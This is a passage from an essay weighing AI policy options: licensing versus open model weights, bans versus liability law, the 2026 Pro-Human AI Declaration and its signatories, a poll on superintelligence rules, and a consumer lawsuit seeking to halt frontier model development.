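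Narayanan and Kapoor argued in May 2026 against extraordinary government intervention in AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they had already opposed policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argued that such policies are hard to enforce as the cost of building a given capability falls, concentrate the market, and leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect all their users at once. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong, such as better computer security and protection for whistleblowers. Their case is strong if AI spreads slowly, because societies then have time to notice mistakes and fix them. If it spreads quickly, governments would need to intervene before they had the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor would want to see. In their joint statement with Kokotajlo's team, they accepted that strong AGI within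 ten years would defeat their view, so whether a government should follow their advice depends largely on how likely it thinks that is.

### Licences and open models

Some of these disagreements lead to incompatible policies. For example, a government might require a licence to release any model above some level of capability. A licence is useful only if the regulator can revoke it, but nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already on thousands of computers. A regulator who feared misuse would therefore have to forbid the open release of the strongest models.

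For a sociotechnical critic, that would worsen the concentration of power. Universities, small companies and poorer countries would have to rent AI from a few corporations, on terms those corporations could change. Licences also favour large firms through compliance costs. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

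Researchers also haven't settled how openly AI models should be released. Of the 15 themes that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified in papers that engage with the other field, openness was the only one whose frequency differed significantly between the modes of engagement. Many of the papers treat openness as a matter of misuse and propose releasing models in stages. Some of the bridging papers also discuss who controls AI and who can afford it. Staged release is a reasonable compromise for a moderately dangerous model, but it only postpones the decision about a model that should never be public.

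### Bans and existing liability

Bans and lawsuits differ mainly in timing. A court usually needs a plaintiff who has already been injured, so the families in the chatbot cases could sue, but human extinction would leave no one to do so. Liability also can't deter a harm larger than the company could ever pay for. A ban applies before the harm occurs, but regulators then need a test for superintelligence that works on unfinished systems.

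Gebru's fear that new rules could weaken old ones has a precedent. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration has approved through its strictest procedure. An AI company with a federal licence might claim the same protection. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a patient sue over a drug's label even though the same agency had approved the label. The rulings differed largely because Congress had written the two laws differently, so Congress can write a licensing act that preserves the right to sue.

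### The declaration of March 2026

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Tegmark helped to coordinate, calls for both a ban and liability. It would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It would also bar AI from serving as a "liability shield", make developers liable for defects and keep AI companies from having undue influence over their own regulation. Several principles address the kinds of harm alleged in the lawsuits over chatbots. For example, companies would have to test chatbots for effects on suicidal thinking before release, and could face criminal penalties over banned products aimed at children.

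The signatories include Bannon; Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser; Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over her son's death; the American Federation of Teachers; and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Whittaker's signature is the most telling, because she had made the distraction argument herself. It suggests that she objected to putting extinction first, and that she can accept a text that lists it alongside monopolies and privacy.

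In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69 percent of 1,004 likely American voters agreed with the conditional ban on superintelligence, and 72 percent chose legal responsibility for AI companies over a lighter approach. At least 41 percent must support both (69 + 72 − 100), so a large share of voters do not see the two as competing. The institute paid for the poll and wrote the questions, some of which contrasted an attractively described option with an unattractively described one, so true support is probably lower.

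The declaration has no principle about discrimination, perhaps because a coalition that runs from Bannon to Public Citizen could not have agreed on one. Parents in the position of the Dutch families would gain a useful right to find out why an AI system had harmed them, but nothing in the declaration would forbid a tax authority from scoring them by nationality. It also omits the workers who label data. The Project Liberty Institute signed but said that the provisions on liability and competition would need "elaboration", and those are the points where licensing and open models conflict. Neither DAIR nor the AI Now Institute endorsed the declaration, and Bender and colleagues mocked "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions".

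### A consumer lawsuit for a halt

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

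The suit seeks roughly what the pause letter sought, but by using an existing law, as Gebru recommends. It also puts the executives in an awkward position, because California's main law of this kind covers both unfair and deceptive practices. The companies are knowingly building something that endangers their customers if the executives' warnings are sincere, and may have misled the public about what they sell if the warnings are marketing, as Gebru thinks. A company could still reply that a small risk justifies caution and research but not a halt, which is close to what Amodei has been saying.

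The plaintiffs face a difficult case. Under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and can win an order to stop a practice but not damages. California's Supreme Court made the first condition easier to meet in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can qualify by spending its own resources to counter the practice. A judge would still have to decide that developing a model, before anyone has bought it, is an unfair business practice, and then define which models are too advanced to build. Judges have little experience with this kind of question, which Congress has not settled, and the plaintiffs want an answer that applies to the whole industry. A narrower order, such as one requiring the companies to substantiate their safety claims, would be easier to grant and would also help users of today's products.
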